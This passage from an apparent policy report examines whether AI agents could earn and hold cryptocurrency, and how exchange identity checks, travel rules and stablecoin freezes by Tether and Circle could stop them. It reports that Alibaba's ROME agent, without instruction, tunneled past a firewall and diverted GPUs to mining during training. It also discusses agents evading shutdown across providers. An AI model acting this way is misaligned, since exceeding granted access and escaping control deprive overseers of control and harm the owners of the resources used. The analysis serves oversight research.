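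Ayrey held the keys to the wallet, so Truth Terminal could post about what it wanted to do with the money but couldn't sign a payment. Brian Armstrong, the head of Coinbase, publicly offered to help it get a wallet of its own. Qu and colleagues describe the bot as "managing" a cryptocurrency wallet and count it as a partial form of self-sovereign agent, which overstates its independence. By their own levels it was at level 1, because level 2 requires an agent to control its funds, and Ayrey could have spent or withheld all of them.

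The money came from speculation, not wages. People bought GOAT because the bot's fame led them to expect that others would buy it. Lobstar Wilde's trading fees came from the same kind of speculation. Qu and colleagues accept that most agents of this kind rely on a single source of income, typically a joke coin, which makes them fragile. Public interest in chatbots with coins is limited, so the method won't work for thousands of agents at once.

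### Mining on somebody else's computers

An agent can also make money by mining, which means doing computation for a blockchain that pays in newly created coins. Mining on rented GPUs generally costs more than it earns, so it is profitable only when somebody else pays for the machine.

An agent at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, started mining cryptocurrency without being told to, according to a technical report its developers released at the end of 2025. They were training a model called ROME to carry out tasks with software tools when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. They first suspected a badly configured machine or an intruder, but their training logs showed that the alerts coincided with runs in which the agent was using tools and executing code. The agent had opened a connection that let an outside computer reach past the firewall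 and had diverted GPUs to mining, though none of its tasks required either.

The logs are good evidence that the agent did this, but not that it was trying to earn money. Training rewarded it for finishing tasks, and mined coins wouldn't have raised its score. It may have repeated a pattern from its training data, where people who break into servers often install mining software. The team reported no coin, wallet or amount, so there is no evidence that the agent could have spent anything it mined. A firewall exposed the mining, and no financial firm was involved.

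Still, the case shows a way around the break-even condition. An agent that uses stolen computing power has almost no costs, so even tiny revenue is profit. Qu and colleagues warn more generally that an agent rewarded for steady revenue may discover that illegal work pays better and drift into it, even if its developer didn't intend it. They think good alignment training would make this less likely but couldn't rule it out.

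### Two objections

One objection is that agents won't earn enough to cover their costs. Qu and colleagues concede that this is true for now, and say it is why no fully self-sovereign agent exists. But they argue that an agent needs only one profitable niche, or occasional good months, and that falling costs will open up more niches.

The rise from 2.5 to 15.8 percent on the Remote Labor Index supports them on agents' ability, but their reply is weaker on profit. Any company running the same model can serve the same niche as an agent, and competition will push the price down toward cost. The niches that stay profitable will probably be those that law-abiding companies avoid, which makes the argument more worrying but limits it to fewer cases.

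The other objection is that cloud companies, platforms and governments will shut such agents down. Qu and colleagues answer that an agent can spread across providers and countries and keep its money in its own wallet, so central control "affects prevalence, not existence". It is hard to dispute that such an agent could exist despite these controls, but governments care mostly about how common such agents are. An agent that has to keep moving, can't rent the best hardware without talking to a salesperson and can't use the large freelance sites will earn less, so it may not meet the break-even condition and survive. Qu and colleagues respond that even a few agents could do great harm, as early computer viruses did.

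Developers' motives also limit the number of agents that nobody can stop. Qu and colleagues argue that independence is good business, because an agent that relies on no single platform is harder to ban. However, a developer who wants the profits needs access to the wallet, and that access lets the developer, or a court that finds the developer, stop the agent. Only agents whose creators gave up the money, as an experiment or out of conviction, can't be stopped this way. For those, Qu and colleagues suggest that courts should be able to freeze or seize the agent's own funds, which is possible only if the agent keeps them in a form that somebody can freeze.

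## How much do identity checks at exchanges stop?

Identity checks stop people who won't give a name from buying cryptocurrency at large, regulated exchanges. They do little to stop an AI agent from spending coins it already has, because an exchange checks the person who opens the account, not the software that later receives the money. The checks are most useful to investigators trying to find out who funded an agent or who turned its payments into cash.

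### What an exchange has to do

Suppose an agent's owner wants to buy 2,000 USDC with bank money and send it to the agent's self-held wallet. That would rent one H100 on Akash for a month. At a regulated exchange, the purchase runs like this:

1. The exchange verifies the owner's identity. It typically asks for a name, an address, a date of birth and a photo of an identity document, and it compares the name with sanctions lists.
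2. The owner pays by bank transfer, from an account whose holder the bank has also identified.
3. The owner asks the exchange to send the coins to the agent's address. The exchange screens the address, usually with software from a company such as Chainalysis or TRM Labs, which label addresses that they link to crime.
4. The exchange applies the "travel rule", which requires financial firms to pass on details of the sender and the recipient. If the address belongs to another exchange, the details go to that company. If it is a self-held wallet, there is no company to receive them, so the exchange asks the owner for the details and keeps them.
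5. The exchange goes on monitoring the account. If something looks suspicious, it files a report with the government, usually without telling the customer.

The exchange can turn the owner away at step 1, refuse the transfer at step 3, or close the account later.

### The rules in force

The travel rule for crypto comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards. It extended its standards to crypto firms in 2018 and 2019, and each country has to write them into its own law. In a July update, FATF (2026) reports that 91 of the 109 countries that answered the question had passed a travel rule, up from 85 of 117 a year earlier.

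Of those 91 countries, 55 (60 percent) had not yet taken any supervisory or enforcement action over the rule, though the update's summary calls this "almost half". The survey relies on countries' own answers, and official assessors have been harsher. They found that only 43 of 149 countries had met or mostly met the requirement that includes the travel rule, although some assessments are several years old. These gaps matter because if an exchange sends a customer's details to a company in a country without the rule, that company may have no duty to check them or send any back.

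In the United States, exchanges' duties come from the Bank Secrecy Act. *The Dark Art of Financial Disguise in Web3* (2025), a survey of laundering methods, lists these duties as identity checks, transaction monitoring and reports of suspicious behavior. American exchanges must report suspicious transactions of $2,000 or more, and the travel rule applies from $3,000. The owner's $2,000 transfer would therefore fall below the travel rule's threshold, but the exchange would still have the owner's name and the agent's address.

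The European Union has applied a travel rule to crypto transfers of any size since December 30, 2024. When a customer transfers more than €1,000 to or from a self-held wallet, the crypto firm must also check whether the customer controls the wallet. If so, the firm has a record that ties the wallet's address to a named person.

A broader EU law, the Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, applies from July 10, 2027. Article 79 bars crypto firms from keeping anonymous accounts or accounts that let customers obscure their transactions, including with privacy coins such as Monero, whose ledgers hide who paid whom. The ban doesn't cover individuals, so a person or an agent could still keep Monero in a self-held wallet, but no regulated EU exchange could handle it for them.

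### What the exchange doesn't learn

An exchange learns who bought the coins but not whether a person or a program holds the key to the receiving address, and no rule requires it to ask. One identity check can also cover many purchases, since 2,000 dollars pays for 200,000 one-cent purchases over x402.

Once the coins are in the agent's wallet, payments to other self-held wallets ("unhosted" in FATF's terms) fall outside the rules. FATF's *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) explains that the standards place duties on intermediaries, not on individuals. If no intermediary takes part, nobody has to identify the payer or report a suspicious payment. In FATF's survey, 58 of the 66 countries that rated the risk of such transfers rated it high, but only 31 of 133 countries said they collect data on these transfers.

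How much an exchange can still do depends on where the agent's money came from.

### An agent with a known sponsor

If the owner buys the coins under their own name, the exchange has a record of the person, the address, the amount and the date. If the agent later defrauds somebody, an investigator can follow the ledger one step back from the agent's address to the exchange, then ask the exchange for the name. The owner may have a good explanation, but the investigator has somebody to question.

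An exchange can't take back coins it has already sent. It can refuse the next transfer, but only if it suspects something. Refusing matters if the agent spends 2,000 dollars a month and earns nothing, because the agent then depends on further transfers.

In a French case that FATF describes, an exchange noticed in early 2025 that a customer was regularly sending small amounts of stablecoins to one outside wallet for no obvious reason. The exchange's software showed that the wallet had dealt directly with sanctioned addresses connected to terrorist financing, and the exchange reported the customer. An owner topping up an agent would make similar transfers. But a new agent's address has no history, so the exchange would learn very little from the transfers alone.

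### An agent with a hidden sponsor

A sponsor who wants to stay hidden can use somebody else's identity. A chapter of Chainalysis's 2026 crime report, republished by Asia Times, describes brokers who recruit people to rent out their accounts at banks and mainstream exchanges. The brokers' advertisements warn recruits that they will bear all the legal consequences. An investigator who traces an agent's money to such an account finds its owner, who may know nothing about the agent. AI may also make it easier to pass a check with an invented identity. FATF wants supervisors to consider whether crypto firms can detect deepfakes and synthetic identities.

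Exchanges can sometimes spot rented accounts from how customers behave. FATF's report describes an Indian exchange that noticed a group of customers who deposited USDT, sold it at once, withdrew rupees and did nothing else. Their internet addresses were in Southeast Asia, and several had logged in from the same device. The exchange reached 21 of them. India's financial intelligence unit concluded that Indians working in scam centers, mainly in Cambodia and Myanmar, were sending their wages home, and it located 241 users in or near scam compounds in Cambodia. Each account could have looked normal on its own, and the exchange found the connection only by comparing them.

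A sponsor can also put many wallets between the purchase and the agent, but investigators can often still trace the money. In *Tracing the Shadows*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested software that automatically traces stolen money on 82 real laundering cases worth over $1 billion. In one case, thieves who took $130 million from the lending service Cream Finance moved it through 31 addresses in four layers. Across all the cases, the software found about 94 percent of the known final destinations. Of the destinations it identified, 94 percent were correct when the money stayed on one blockchain and 88 percent when it moved between several.

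Those results apply only partly to agents. The software always started from a known thief's address and stopped when money entered a mixer. An investigator tracing an agent's funding would instead work backwards from an agent that may not have done anything wrong yet. If the trail reaches an exchange account, the exchange can freeze what is left in it and hand over the customer's records. The trail may end if it reaches a broker who never asked for a name.

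### An agent that earns its coins

An agent that earns its cryptocurrency doesn't buy it from an exchange, so it gets the money without an identity check. There is little evidence yet that agents can live on their earnings (see the previous section). If one could, exchanges would only be able to check the people the agent pays, when those people sell the cryptocurrency for ordinary money.

Workers and data centers that the agent pays will probably sell some of the coins at an exchange, which identifies them and screens their deposits. If the exchange considers the agent's address risky, it can refuse the deposits or freeze their accounts. Suppliers might then stop dealing with the agent, even if nobody has found it, because its money would be worth less to them.

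The exchange would need a reason to consider the address risky, though. Screening software labels addresses with a known connection to crime or sanctions, and an agent that earns money by writing product descriptions has none. Being an AI isn't a crime, and exchanges have no list of agents to check against. If suppliers spend the coins instead of cashing them out, the exchange can't screen them at all.

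FATF says governments should watch for people buying goods and services with stablecoins and rarely needing an exchange. This already happens in some illegal trade. According to FATF, North Korean organizations have used USDT in deals for military equipment and copper for munitions. Tether can still freeze USDT, a control separate from identity checks at exchanges.

### Routes outside the large exchanges

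Decentralized exchanges are smart contracts that swap one token for another. They have no accounts and generally don't identify anyone. An agent can use one to turn ether into USDC, for example, but it can't buy its first coins there because a smart contract can't receive a bank transfer. FATF expects countries to regulate whoever controls such a service, but its standards don't cover a service that nobody controls. Only four of the 142 countries that answered a survey require any of these services to have a license, and two have licensed one.

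In person-to-person trading, a seller exchanges coins directly for cash or a bank transfer. Some sellers find buyers through platforms that check identities, while others are informal brokers who don't. Crypto cash machines take banknotes and send coins to an address. Operators in many countries must identify customers, but FATF reports that professional launderers use the machines. An agent can't hand over banknotes, so it needs a human helper for both routes.

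Offshore exchanges serve customers in countries where they have no license. FATF found that some lower their identity requirements to attract business, and some advise customers to conceal where they are. Many depend on accounts at larger exchanges to trade and to reach the banking system, and some open those accounts by posing as ordinary customers. A larger exchange can cut off a smaller one if it notices who its customer is. Governments have also issued public warnings, had offshore exchanges' apps removed from app stores and cut exchanges off from domestic banks. Of the 114 countries that license exchanges, 39 also require a license from certain offshore companies.

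### What the crime figures count

Chainalysis and TRM Labs publish the best-known estimates of crime on blockchains. TRM Labs' *2026 Crypto Crime Report* (2026) puts illicit volume in 2025 at $158 billion, or 1.2 percent of the activity it could attribute to known services and wallets. Chainalysis estimates $154 billion for the year, which Gizmodo reports was under one percent of transactions.

TRM Labs defines "illicit" funds as money stolen in hacks plus money sent to addresses that it has linked to criminals, terrorists or sanctioned parties on five blockchains. The total includes $72 billion in transactions with A7A5, a token pegged to the Russian ruble, and would be about $86 billion without them. Sanctions cover A7A5, but TRM Labs acknowledges that not all use of the token is sanctions evasion, and it thinks about 34 percent of A7A5's trading volume was people trading with themselves.

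The definition also excludes crimes that start with ordinary money, such as drug sales for cash, even if the proceeds later become cryptocurrency. It leaves out addresses that nobody has labeled yet, so the totals usually rise as investigators find more. Chainalysis later raised its 2024 estimate from $40.9 billion to more than $57 billion.

An independent study suggests that the labels can miss many illicit addresses. According to Thomson Reuters, the study compared Chainalysis's labels with samples of addresses from three known illicit services. Chainalysis had identified 95 percent of the sampled addresses at Wall Street Market and 79 percent at Hansa Market, both online black markets, but only 25 percent at BestMixer, a mixer. An exchange that relies on such labels will let some criminal money through, especially if the owner has tried to hide it. Both companies sell these labels to exchanges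 and governments, so they have a commercial interest in the problem looking large and their products looking effective.

### How much still goes through exchanges

Criminals appear to be using large exchanges less, but many still depend on them. TRM Labs found that money moving between sanctioned parties and centralized exchanges (those run by a company) fell by nearly 30 percent between 2024 and 2025. Money moving between those parties and decentralized services, or high-risk services that don't check identities, rose by over 200 percent. TRM Labs says the likely reasons are better screening by exchanges and fear of having funds frozen. These percentages measure change, so they don't show which route carried more money.

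Chainalysis reports a similar shift among investment scammers who first win a victim's trust. They have steadily reduced their use of centralized exchanges, possibly because exchanges can freeze funds. Chinese-language laundering networks now handle more than 10 percent of the money stolen in these scams. Chainalysis estimates that these networks processed $16.1 billion in 2025, about a fifth of the $82 billion it counted as laundered. It also says that money going into them has grown 7,325 times faster since 2020 than illicit money going into centralized exchanges. The ratio is so large mainly because the networks started from almost nothing.

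The networks don't replace exchanges entirely. Chainalysis found that the brokers who rent people's accounts often send money to mainstream exchanges, where it probably goes into an account in a recruit's name. *2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2026), a study of crime on the Ethereum and Tron blockchains, likewise concludes that criminals' dependence on stablecoins and centralized exchanges "remained intact". None of this gives a reliable figure for the share of criminal money that exchanges cash out. A rented account looks like an ordinary customer's, so any count would probably be too low.

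Exchange checks make crime more expensive. Chainalysis reports that some dealers openly sell stolen coins for 10 to 20 percent less than the normal price. The discount compensates the buyer for the risk that an exchange will freeze the coins or report the buyer, so it is a rough measure of what the checks achieve. An agent living on crime would lose a similar share of its income if it, or the people it paid, had to sell coins this way. That could ruin an agent that is barely breaking even, but it would matter little to a thief with low costs.

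Exchanges also have little time to act. The same dealers cleared their largest transactions in an average of 1.6 minutes in late 2025. A report that someone reads the next morning may help an investigation, but it won't stop the transfer.

### Closing an exchange: Garantex and Grinex

Governments can also try to close an exchange that ignores the rules. Garantex, a Moscow-based exchange, kept trading after the United States sanctioned it in April 2022. On March 6, 2025, the United States, working with Germany and Finland, seized its web domain and froze more than $26 million in cryptocurrency, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). American prosecutors charged two of its executives. ICIJ (2025), a network of investigative journalists, reported that one of them, Aleksej Besciokov, was arrested in India and died in custody there that August before trial.

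TRM Labs found that Telegram channels linked to Garantex quickly began promoting a new exchange, Grinex, and that Garantex's assets moved there partly through the token A7A5. The Moscow Times (2026) reports that Promsvyazbank, a Russian bank linked to the defense industry, and the fugitive banker Ilan Şor backed the token. Britain and the United States sanctioned Grinex in August 2025, but it stayed open for another eight months.

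Sanctions alone didn't shut down the exchange Grinex. It closed on April 16, 2026, after losing about a billion rubles ($13.7 million) in a hack, which it blamed on Western intelligence agencies. Chainalysis doubted this because the thieves moved the money in ways that didn't resemble a state operation, according to ThaiCERT's *Crypto Platform Grinex Shuts Down After $13.7 Million Breach* (2026). The loss looks small for an exchange of its size, so it may have had other reasons to close.

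Some people think the closure harmed Russian sanctions evasion. Nick Harris, who runs a company that recovers stolen cryptocurrency, argues in DL News' *How crypto exchange Grinex shuttering poses 'serious damage'* that Russian businesses relied on Grinex to turn rubles into money they could use abroad. DL News says the exchange handled nearly $100 billion in A7A5 in 2025. That is hard to reconcile with TRM Labs' figure of $72 billion for the whole token, and much of the trading was probably artificial.

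But other exchanges were available. TRM Labs identified several platforms in Kyrgyzstan with almost the same interface and underlying systems as Garantex. Britain added four more exchanges to its sanctions in May 2026, a month after Grinex closed, according to PISM's *Countering the use of crypto-assets to circumvent sanctions against Russia*. TRM Labs recommends targeting the systems that these exchanges share instead of individual brands. This seems sensible because the operators replaced the Garantex name within weeks, whereas a wallet system and a network of brokers take longer to rebuild.

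Garantex is an extreme case because its customers had the support of a bank and a government. An exchange that relied on AI agents for its business would have no such protection, and closing it would probably be easier. But an agent could use an exchange that survives because other customers need it.

### The privacy objection

Critics of rules on self-held wallets say these rules expose people more than ordinary banking rules do. Banks keep their customers' payments private, but most blockchains publish payments without names. Once an exchange records that an address belongs to a particular person, anyone who obtains that record can look up every past and future payment from that address.

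Exchanges sometimes lose the identity records they collect. Coinbase disclosed in May 2025 that criminals had bribed some of its overseas support staff to copy customers' names, home addresses and images of identity documents. A thief who knows a customer's blockchain address can also see how much money it holds. Critics say honest people bear most of this risk, because criminals can pay to use someone else's identity.

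Regulators reply that the rules apply to companies, not to people with wallets. Under FATF's standards, two people with self-held wallets can pay each other without telling anyone. An exchange has to ask about a self-held wallet only when its customer sends money to it or receives money from it. FATF also argues that investigators need the identity records companies collect as well as the public ledger, because criminals can keep switching to new addresses. Transparency International U.S. (2026), an anti-corruption group, accepts that blockchains leave useful trails but argues that tracing money afterwards can't replace a duty to stop it in real time.

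The reply is convincing about who has to follow the rules, but it doesn't address stolen records. The EU's €1,000 threshold for checking who controls a wallet is a partial compromise because it exempts small transfers, but it would also exempt many agents. By the figures above, €1,000 pays for more than 100,000 one-cent x402 purchases or at least two weeks of an H100.

A country could go further and forbid its exchanges to send coins to self-held wallets, an option FATF's guidance leaves open. An owner there could then fund an agent only through a hosted wallet, where a company can refuse payments. The ban would also stop customers who have ordinary reasons to hold their own coins, and it would not affect an agent that earns its money from other wallets.

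## Which stablecoins can be frozen, by whom and how fast?

Tether and Circle, which issue the two largest stablecoins, USDT and USDC, can freeze their own tokens at any address, including a wallet whose owner keeps the only key. When thieves robbed the exchange Binance on October 29, 2026, the two companies froze about $1.8 billion within an hour of the first transfer. The thieves kept what they had taken in bitcoin and ether, or swapped into them, because those have no issuer that can freeze them. An AI agent's stablecoins are just as easy to freeze, but an agent that spends a few cents at a time is harder to target because the issuer first has to learn which address to block.

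### The list inside the token

Besides each address's balance, the USDC contract stores a mark that shows whether the address is blocked. Only one address, which the contract calls the "blacklister", can change the marks, and Circle controls it. Suppose Circle wants to freeze an agent's 2,000 USDC on Base:

1. Circle decides to block the agent's address.
2. It signs a transaction from the blacklister address, naming the agent's address.
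3. Base puts the transaction into a block, usually within seconds, and the mark changes.
4. The contract now rejects every transfer to or from the agent's address. An x402 payment fails too, because the function that x402 uses checks the payer and the payee against the same marks.

The 2,000 USDC stay visible in the agent's balance, but nobody can spend them. The agent can still use its key to move ether or any other token from the same address. It can also move USDC on Ethereum or Polygon until Circle blocks the address there, because Circle's contract on each network keeps its own list of blocked addresses. On Solana, Circle instead freezes the individual account that holds the tokens.

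Circle can also pause every USDC transfer on a network and replace the contract's code with a new version.

Tether's contract on Ethereum works in much the same way, with two differences. It stops a blocked address from sending USDT but not from receiving it, so anything that arrives later gets stuck too. Tether can also destroy the frozen tokens. If a thief holds 1,000 stolen USDT, Tether can block the thief's address, set its balance to zero, and issue 1,000 new USDT to the victim or the police. The total supply of USDT and the dollars backing it stay the same. This is the closest thing a blockchain offers to reversing a bank payment, and the thief can't prevent it even with the address's private key.

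| | USDC | USDT |
|---|---|---|
| Who changes the list | Circle, through one designated address | Tether, through a wallet that needs several signatures |
| Can a frozen address send the token? | No | No |
| Can it receive the token? | No | Yes |
| Can the issuer destroy the frozen tokens? | The contract has had no function for it | Yes |
| Can the issuer halt all transfers? | Yes | Yes |

Circle could still repay a victim without destroying the stolen coins. If it never unblocks the thief's address, nobody will redeem the coins there, and the dollars behind them can back new coins for the victim.

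Tether can be slow to freeze an address because several signers must approve it. One signer proposes the freeze on the blockchain and others confirm it, so the proposal is public before the freeze takes effect. AMLBot, a company that sells address screening, reported in May 2025 that owners of some blocked addresses had moved about $78 million between proposal and confirmation, a gap that lasted 44 minutes in one case. That is a small part of what Tether has frozen, but the owners who moved it were watching for the freeze.

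### What the two companies have frozen

AMLBot's *Stablecoin Freezes 2023–2025* counts freezes on Ethereum and Tron, a blockchain that carries a large share of USDT payments. Over the three years, Tether blocked 7,268 addresses holding $3.29 billion, and Circle blocked 372 addresses holding $109 million. Tether froze about 30 times as much money at about 20 times as many addresses. (AMLBot says more than 30 times for addresses too, which doesn't match its own counts.) USDT's larger supply doesn't explain the gap, because it was only about two and a half times USDC's at the end of 2025.

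AMLBot attributes the difference between Tether and Circle to policy. Tether works with police and blockchain analytics companies and will freeze an address at their request. Since December 2023 it has also frozen wallets on OFAC's sanctions list, under a policy it described as voluntary. Circle responds only to court orders and sanctions, according to AMLBot. Criminals' preference for USDT probably also explains some of the difference, because it leaves Circle with fewer stolen funds to freeze.

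Tether froze $1.26 billion in 2025 and destroyed more than half of it, according to the blockchain security firm BlockSec. It later unfroze 3.6 percent of the addresses. This low rate could mean that Tether rarely makes mistakes, or that people whose addresses it froze by mistake rarely persuade it to release them. The ledger records releases but not the reasons for them, so it isn't possible to tell which explanation is right from the rate alone.

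Freezes after the Binance theft raised these totals in one evening. The $1.57 billion that Tether's chief executive announced brings Tether's total since the start of 2023 to at least $4.86 billion, and Circle's $823 million brings its total to at least $932 million. Circle froze about seven and a half times as much that evening as in the previous three years combined. Both totals leave out every other freeze in 2026.

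### The Binance theft, minute by minute

*How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour* (Chowdhary, 2026) summarizes the report on the theft from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. According to Binance's report, the attackers used an employee's computer and the company's internal AI tool on October 20 to compromise two engineers who worked on its wallets. On October 29 they reached the system that signs payments. Binance says its investigation doesn't establish that an AI model planned or carried out the theft on its own.

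The attackers emptied Binance's internet-connected wallets on ten blockchains, mostly within about 20 minutes. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance* (2026) attributes the theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group. Reiner (2026), in *FBI*, reports that the bureau also ties the theft to the group. North Korea's mission to the United Nations denied the accusation.

The main transfers began at 4:05 in the afternoon, New York time. Taylor Monahan, a researcher with the security collective SEAL, contacted Tether 33 minutes later, at 4:38. Tether blocked the main receiving wallet 23 minutes after that, at 5:01, and Circle followed at 5:04, both before Binance's first public statement at 5:15. The freezing transaction takes only seconds, so nearly all of the delay came from people noticing the theft, working out where the money was and deciding what to do.

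Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), a blog post that relays TRM Labs' count, lists what each organization stopped:

| Who acted | What they stopped | Time since the main transfers began |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 971.1 million USDT at first, about 1.77 billion in all | 56 minutes for the first freeze |
| Circle | 823 million USDC, and 1.56 million later | 59 minutes |
| Ripple | 40.5 million RLUSD, its dollar token | 1 hour 56 minutes |
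| World Liberty Financial | 27.8 million USD1, its dollar token | 2 hours 5 minutes |
| Arbitrum's Security Council | 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB, worth about $30 million | 4 hours 3 minutes |

These add up to about $2.7 billion, or 42 percent of the theft. Other counts range from $2.54 billion to about $3 billion because they were made at different hours, and TRM Labs gives a higher figure for Tether than the chief executive does. By November 3 Binance put the amount "frozen or intercepted" at $2.85 billion.

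Circle's freeze seems inconsistent with a policy of waiting for court orders. It came 26 minutes after Monahan's message to Tether, which is hardly enough time for a judge to hear a case. Circle says it froze the money "in coordination with law enforcement". Either it interprets its policy as covering urgent police requests, or it made an exception for the largest theft on record. Victims of smaller thefts can't count on Circle acting as quickly.

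### What got away

TRM Labs estimated that the attackers still held about $2.4 billion in ether and bitcoin. They also kept 233 million XRP, worth about $296 million. Ripple, the company most closely associated with XRP, could freeze its dollar token RLUSD but not XRP.

Some of the freezable money escaped too. The attackers sold about 325 million USDT for ether worth roughly $285 million, a loss of 12 percent. They put another 300 million USDT into JustLend, a lending service on Tron, and 60 million into Aave, a similar service, where they borrowed 19,760 ether against it. If those sums and the 1.77 billion Tether froze were all the USDT they took, Tether froze a little over 70 percent of it.

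Freezing by address can't single out the money in JustLend, because the lending service keeps every depositor's tokens at the address of one smart contract. Tether could block that address, but doing so would also lock up every other depositor's tokens. That is probably why Novaknown lists the 300 million as unfrozen.

The attackers accepted a 12 percent loss because they expected a freeze to take everything if they waited. They also had far more USDT than buyers could absorb in an hour. Novaknown reports that Bitquery estimated the attackers lost about $119 million in total to bad prices. Traders, their bots and the operators who put transactions into blocks collected most of it.

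TraderTraitor also stole $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. Weeks later, the authorities and companies involved had frozen only about $43 million, or 3 percent. People responded quickly to both thefts, but the Bybit money was almost all ether, whereas Binance's wallets held billions of dollars in stablecoins.

Some people lost access to money they hadn't stolen. World Liberty Financial froze the USD1 in Binance's compromised wallet. Binance halted withdrawals, and customers who had borrowed to trade couldn't add funds to protect their positions, so the exchange closed those positions at a loss. Binance has promised to cover its customers' losses. Aave froze the markets the attackers had used, which affected its other users. Daodu (2026) warns in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* that people who trade directly with strangers may have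 their addresses blacklisted if a buyer pays them with stolen USDT.

### Dollars that nobody can freeze

Bitcoin and ether have no issuer, so nobody keeps a list of blocked addresses for them. Their prices move, though, so a seller who charges one cent may end up with more or less than that.

Ether is also less safe from interference on some networks other than Ethereum. Arbitrum runs on top of Ethereum, and its Security Council used its emergency powers to take 8,426 ether out of the attackers' wallet without their signature. Other networks built on Ethereum, including Base, also have keyholders who can change their core contracts. An agent that keeps ether on Base therefore has to trust those keyholders, which it wouldn't have to do on Ethereum.

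A few dollar tokens have no freeze function. One is LUSD, from a project called Liquity. Nobody can change its contracts, so a freeze function can't be added later. A user creates LUSD by locking up ether worth at least 110 percent of the amount. To create 2,000 LUSD when ether costs $2,000, the user has to lock up at least 1.1 ether, worth $2,200. If ether's price falls and the collateral is worth less than 110 percent of the debt, the contract takes the ether and uses it to cover the debt. Anyone can also exchange one LUSD for a dollar's worth of ether, minus a fee, which keeps the price of LUSD near a dollar. No step needs a bank account or a company, so no company can block an address.

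The drawback of LUSD is that somebody must lock up more than a dollar to create each dollar of it, which limits the supply. In 2025, the LUSD in circulation was worth only tens of millions of dollars, compared with well over a hundred billion for USDT.

DAI is much larger, and its contract also lacks a blocked-address list. But part of its backing has been USDC and other assets that companies hold. Circle couldn't block one person's DAI, though it could freeze the USDC in DAI's reserves, harming everyone who holds DAI. DAI briefly fell well below a dollar in March 2023, when USDC was in trouble after a bank holding some of Circle's cash failed.

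An agent can easily hold LUSD or DAI, but spending them is harder because nearly all x402 sellers ask for USDC. The agent would have to swap into USDC just before each purchase, and the seller would then hold tokens that Circle can freeze.

### How a freeze would reach an agent that spends cents

Circle could stop almost any agent that pays over x402 by freezing its address, which takes one transaction per network. Identifying the address is harder. An issuer usually learns of one from a victim, the police, a court, a sanctions list or an analytics company that has traced stolen money, all of which start from a known crime. An agent's payments of a few cents are unlikely to trigger any of these, and they fall below the amounts that monitoring software looks for.

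The record also suggests that issuers reserve freezes for large sums. From 2023 through 2025, Tether's average freeze was about $450,000 per address, and Circle's was about $290,000. Tether blocked six to seven addresses a day, while Circle blocked one every three days. The lnpay cluster on Base had 337 paying wallets, almost as many as Circle blocked in three years. An issuer with the list could block that many addresses in an afternoon, but someone would have to show that one operator controlled them all and had done something wrong.

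A freeze also locks only what an address holds at that moment. The Binance attackers lost more than $2 billion in stablecoins because they couldn't sell everything in an hour. An agent that buys one-cent answers needs only a few dollars in its wallet, so its owner can lose no more than that. If the owner has other money, the agent can resume from a new address.

Freezing a seller's address could do more damage than freezing a buyer's. A seller's 402 reply names the address that takes the payment. If the seller is an agent offering stolen data, for example, and Circle blocks that address, every buyer's payment fails at once. The seller can put a new address in its replies, but the new address has no payment history for buyers and indexes to check, and any earnings still at the old one are stuck. This would harm an agent that depends on its earnings much more than one with a sponsor.

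Blocking a facilitator's address wouldn't stop the payments it submits, because the USDC function that x402 uses checks the blocklist only for the payer and the payee, not for the address that submits the payment.

If Circle blocks an agent during a session, the seller may go unpaid despite having done nothing wrong. Suppose the agent has locked one dollar of USDC in a contract and spent four cents. When the session closes, the contract has to pay the seller four cents and return 96 cents to the agent, but the refund fails because USDC can't move to a blocked address. If the contract makes both transfers in one transaction, the failed refund cancels the seller's payment too, unless the contract's designers planned for this.

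### What American law requires of issuers

President Trump signed the GENIUS Act, the first US federal law for stablecoin issuers, on July 18, 2025. It allows only licensed companies to issue payment stablecoins in the United States and treats those companies as financial institutions under the Bank Secrecy Act. An issuer must be technically able to block, freeze and reject transactions that break the law, and must obey "lawful orders".

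Under the Act, a lawful order must come from a court or an authorized federal agency and require the issuer to seize, freeze, burn or prevent the transfer of its stablecoins. It must identify the coins or accounts "with reasonable particularity", and the people affected must be able to seek review. An order to freeze three named addresses would qualify, but an order to freeze all AI agents would almost certainly not, because nobody could tell which accounts it covered. Because an order can require burning, Circle may need to add that power, which Tether already has.

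Regulators have been filling in the details:

- In April 2026 the Treasury's FinCEN and OFAC proposed rules on money laundering and sanctions for issuers. The duty to freeze would reach transfers between strangers, but the duties to monitor payments and report suspicious ones would not.
- In June 2026 regulators proposed rules on how issuers identify their customers.
- In October 2026 a federal bank regulator issued its final rule for the issuers it supervises, effective January 18, 2027. The Act itself takes effect by the same date.

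The April proposal matters most for agents. It would require Circle to identify its direct customers, such as an exchange that buys a million USDC from it, watch their transactions and report anything suspicious. When an agent pays a seller in USDC, neither is dealing with Circle. Circle would have to stop the payment if it broke sanctions or violated an order, but it wouldn't have to check such payments for signs of crime.

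A practical argument for drawing the line there is that an issuer has no relationship with most holders and knows only their addresses. A duty to report suspicious payments among strangers could produce millions of reports about people nobody can name. The drawback is a gap that suits small, automated payments. The issuer can stop these payments but has no duty to monitor them, while the exchange has that duty but sees only the first purchase. If the agencies adopt the proposal in this form, the government or a private analyst will still have to find the agent.

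Sanctions are stricter than the other rules because American companies can be liable for a breach they didn't intend. Circle therefore has a reason to screen addresses against OFAC's list even without a monitoring duty. An agent would pass if its address isn't on the list and has no obvious link to one that is.

The Act also applies to foreign issuers such as Tether, which is based in El Salvador. American platforms may offer a foreign company's stablecoin only if the company can obey lawful US orders and does so. From July 2028 they may offer only stablecoins from licensed issuers or from foreign issuers that meet the Act's conditions. Tether has launched a separate token, USAT, for the American market through a US bank. Two people, or two programs, can still send each other USDT from their own wallets. The Act exempts direct transfers between two individuals acting for themselves, although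 Congress wrote that exemption for people, not software.

### Wrongful freezes

Critics object that a stablecoin issuer can freeze someone's money without a hearing, even if the owner never agreed to a contract with it. The owner has to find out why and contest the freeze afterwards.

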